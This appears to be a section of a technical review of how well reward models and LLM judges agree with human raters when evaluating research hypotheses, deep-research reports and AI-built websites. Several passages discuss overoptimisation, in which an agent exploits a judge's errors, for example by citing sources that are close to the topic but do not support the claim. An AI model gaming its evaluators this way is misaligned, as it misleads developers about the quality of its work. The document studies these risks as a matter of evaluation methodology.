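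A public reward model might favour plans with extra steps merely because they look thorough. The 750-word limit reduces length bias, but an LLM can still fit more experiments within it. Similarly, a travel itinerary with a backup restaurant for every meal and three routes to every museum would look well prepared but be tiresome to follow. A developer who wants to avoid this should ask people about feasibility separately, or train a reward model on those answers alone.

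### Scientists' ratings of AI-written hypotheses

The closest comparison between a held-out reward model, an LLM judge and human raters concerns research hypotheses. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 26 LLMs propose hypotheses from the background and central puzzle of recent preprints. They asked each preprint's authors to rate hypotheses generated from it, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

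The researchers turned these ratings into pairs, each made up of two hypotheses rated by the same scientist, and held out 5,000 pairs for testing. The table shows how often each evaluator picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher:

| Evaluator | Feasibility | Probability of being true | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 53% | 55% | 49% |
| o4-mini Deep Research as a judge | 41% | 55% | 43% |
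| Reward model trained on biologists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 69% |
| Reward model trained on social scientists' ratings | 62% | 67% | 64% |

The Skywork model matched 70.6% of votes on chat responses in PPE, but here it was barely better than guessing. Even if its mistakes favoured neither agent, an evaluator with 53% accuracy would need about 27,000 tasks to detect that people prefer a new agent's output on 60% of them.

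The judge may have scored below 50% because it rated some pairs as ties, rather than because it preferred the worse hypotheses. Bao and colleagues found that LLM judges gave most hypotheses similar ratings, slightly above the middle of the scale. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge preferred the same hypothesis as the scientist, so a tie apparently counted as incorrect. If the judge tied on 20% of the feasibility pairs, giving it half a point for each would raise its accuracy from 41% to 51%. A scalar reward model rarely produces ties, so the table probably exaggerates Skywork's lead.

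Training on scientists' ratings helped much more than switching between public evaluators. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B with the Bradley-Terry loss, adding a margin that grew with the difference between the two ratings. They compare the model's accuracy with the 61% rate at which peer reviewers agreed about which of two conference submissions was better. But that rate doesn't show how much human agreement to expect on this task, because the reviewers judged other people's finished papers, while the scientists judged short hypotheses based on their own papers.

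The results suggest that a developer with a specialised agent should collect some ratings from specialists before trusting a public reward model. They don't show whether any of these evaluators would detect overoptimization, because Bao and colleagues didn't train the LLMs against a scorer.

The choice of rater also matters. *TIGER* (2026) describes separate reward models for five raters of research ideas, some of them LLMs. For every rater, the model trained on that rater's own scores was the most accurate. On ratings by the LLM Haiku, the model trained on Haiku's ratings was 9.0 percentage points more accurate than a model trained on those of another LLM, Terra (95% interval 5.6 to 12.5). So a reward model trained on an LLM's ratings learns that LLM's particular preferences, not just standards that LLMs share.

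### Research reports re-scored by another company's judge

A developer can also improve an agent by rewriting its prompts. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, did this for an agent built on GPT-5.4 that searches a fixed set of documents and writes reports with citations. GPT-5.5 read records of the agent's runs, with comments from the judges, and rewrote the two prompts that control the agent. Two smaller OpenAI models judged whether the cited sources were relevant and supported the claims. A wrong answer reduced the whole score to zero.

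GPT-5.5 learned from 24 tasks, and Lumer and colleagues used another 24 to choose the best prompts. The score rose by 0.202 on the second 24, but by only 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107) on 500 tasks about different topics. They attribute most of the difference to selecting prompts with noisy judges and few tasks. The same judges also scored the 500 tasks, so some of the 0.079 gain could come from exploiting the judges' errors.

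To test whether the improvement was an artefact of using judges from the same family as the agent, Lumer and colleagues re-scored 12 of the new tasks with Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from another company and had no part in the optimisation. The gain was 0.129 with Claude as the judge and 0.069 with the original judges, and they conclude that the improvement isn't such an artefact.

Twelve tasks are too few to support that conclusion. In the 500-task test, the average gain was 0.079, which was 0.247 times the standard deviation of the changes, so the standard deviation was about 0.32. With 12 tasks, that gives a standard error of about 0.09 and a 95% interval that extends about 0.20 on either side of the average. The interval for the original judges' gain is then −0.13 to 0.27. If Claude's scores vary as much, its interval is −0.07 to 0.33.

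Both intervals include zero and overlap almost entirely. The difference between the two gains may be more precise than either gain, because both judges scored the same reports. How much more precise depends on how closely the two judges' scores vary together, which Lumer and colleagues don't report. If they saved the reports from all 500 tasks, re-scoring them would give a much more precise estimate without running the agent again.

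They also compared the judges with one author's labels. On 45 pairs of a claim and a source, the original relevance judge agreed with the author 77.8% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.23. In all ten disagreements, the author accepted a source that the judge rejected. Only one set of counts fits these results:

| | Author says relevant | Author says irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge says relevant | 33 | 0 | 33 |
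| Judge says irrelevant | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 43 | 2 | 45 |

The judge and the author agree on 35 of the 45 pairs, but the author calls nearly every source relevant, so chance agreement is 71.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.778 − 0.713) / (1 − 0.713), or 0.23. An evaluator that called every source relevant would agree with the author on 95.6% of pairs and have a kappa of zero. The sample contains only two irrelevant sources, so it provides almost no evidence about how often the judge accepts irrelevant sources, which is the error that an optimised agent could exploit.

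The check on factual support is more informative. The original judge agreed with the author on 80.0% of pairs (kappa 0.60), and in seven of its nine mistakes, it accepted a source that was close to the topic but didn't support the claim. Claude also agreed with the author on 80.0% of pairs. Knowing whether the two judges made their nine mistakes on the same pairs would help show whether Claude was an independent check.

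A separate experiment suggests that a scalar reward model would be of little use to this kind of optimiser. The prompts GPT-5.5 rewrote gained 0.075 on new tasks when it received comments on each part of the score, and lost 0.021 when it received only a single number. There were only two runs of each version, but a developer who optimises prompts this way probably loses little by reserving a scalar reward model for the final check.

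### What using a website adds

People who compare websites usually try them out, while most automated evaluators see only the code. Chi and colleagues tested evaluators on 6,858 votes from people who had spent one to ten minutes using two websites. Some evaluators also received a recording of an AI agent trying each site for up to 30 steps.

Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, matched 65.6% of votes with the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with a recording as well. GPT 5.6 Luna didn't improve significantly with either. The reward model improved from 68.2% to 70.2% according to one part of the paper, though another part gives its accuracy as 70.8%. It beat Gemini by only one or two points, even though it was trained on earlier votes from the same platform.

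Recordings help reveal faults that are hard to find in the code. On a separate set of games, GPT 5.6 Sol recognised 71.1% of broken features when it could play the game and 63.0% when it could only inspect the code. An itinerary can have similar faults, such as a train that looks suitable but turns out to be unavailable when someone tries to book it.

When reward models judged games without the code, they matched 64.4% of votes with only the first frame, 67.8% with four frames and 69.3% with all 26, so a short recording provided much of the benefit. In another test on games, adding the agent's written actions and reasoning to the code changed accuracy by only 0.03 points. This is a reason to try giving an evaluator of travel plans the tool results without the agent's commentary, though the two tasks may differ.

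### Evidence from a different source

A reward model can lose accuracy when its evidence comes from a different source than in training. Chi and colleagues collected recordings in three ways. In the first, a program clicked at random on buttons and other controls. In the second, an LLM planned all its actions in advance. In the third, it chose each action after seeing the result of the last one. They trained reward models on each kind, without the websites' code, and tested them on all three:

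| Recordings used in training | Tested on random clicks | Tested on actions planned in advance | Tested on step-by-step choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicks | 67.95% | 68.05% | 68.85% |
| Actions planned in advance | 67.72% | 69.03% | 68.67% |
| Step-by-step choices | 67.29% | 68.39% | 70.07% |

On each kind of test recording, the model trained on that kind was the most accurate. The model trained on step-by-step recordings was 2.8 points less accurate when tested on random clicks. About 2.1 points of this drop come from random clicks being less informative, since even the model trained on them reached only 67.95%. The other 0.7 points come from the mismatch with training. Chi and colleagues tested only one model for each row, so the smaller differences are tentative.

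Chi and colleagues found a larger loss when they changed which LLM made the recordings. Reward models trained on games recorded by GPT 5.4 Mini lost 2.7 to 3.1 points when given recordings by Qwen3.5-27B. They attribute this to Qwen being worse at using the games. But the reward models also became less accurate than models of the same size trained on code alone. A model could have relied on the code if the new recordings had merely been uninformative, so the recordings' unfamiliarity probably made the loss worse.

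If an old travel agent's prices come from one booking service and a new agent's from another, the reward model may judge one agent's plans less accurately than the other's, which could distort a comparison between them. A developer can avoid this by having the same script look up the prices and timetables for both agents' plans. If the script changes, the developer should measure the reward model's agreement with people again.

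### Held-out votes and held-out evaluators

All the test votes on websites were newer than the training votes, so they measure how well the reward model predicts votes it wasn't trained on. Whether it is a held-out evaluator depends instead on whether it was used to train the agent being tested. Chi and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen-3.5-9B to build websites using a reward model that was given only recordings, and another using a reward model that was given only code. The test votes were still new to both reward models, but neither was held out from the agent it had been used to train.

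Each copy scored higher on the reward model that trained it, so other measurements are more useful. The copy trained with recordings wrote 35.7% less code and failed to produce a working build on 11.5% of test requests, compared with 18.7% for the other copy. Both copies lost reward for failed builds, so that penalty alone doesn't explain the difference.

Chi and colleagues then used a separate LLM judge to compare the original Qwen with the copy trained with recordings. Among websites that built and displayed correctly, training improved the win rate by 6.7 percentage points. They do not report using this judge in the training, so it was a held-out evaluator. But they had calibrated it to data from Arena, the platform that also supplied the reward model's training votes, so the two evaluators may share the biases of Arena's users.
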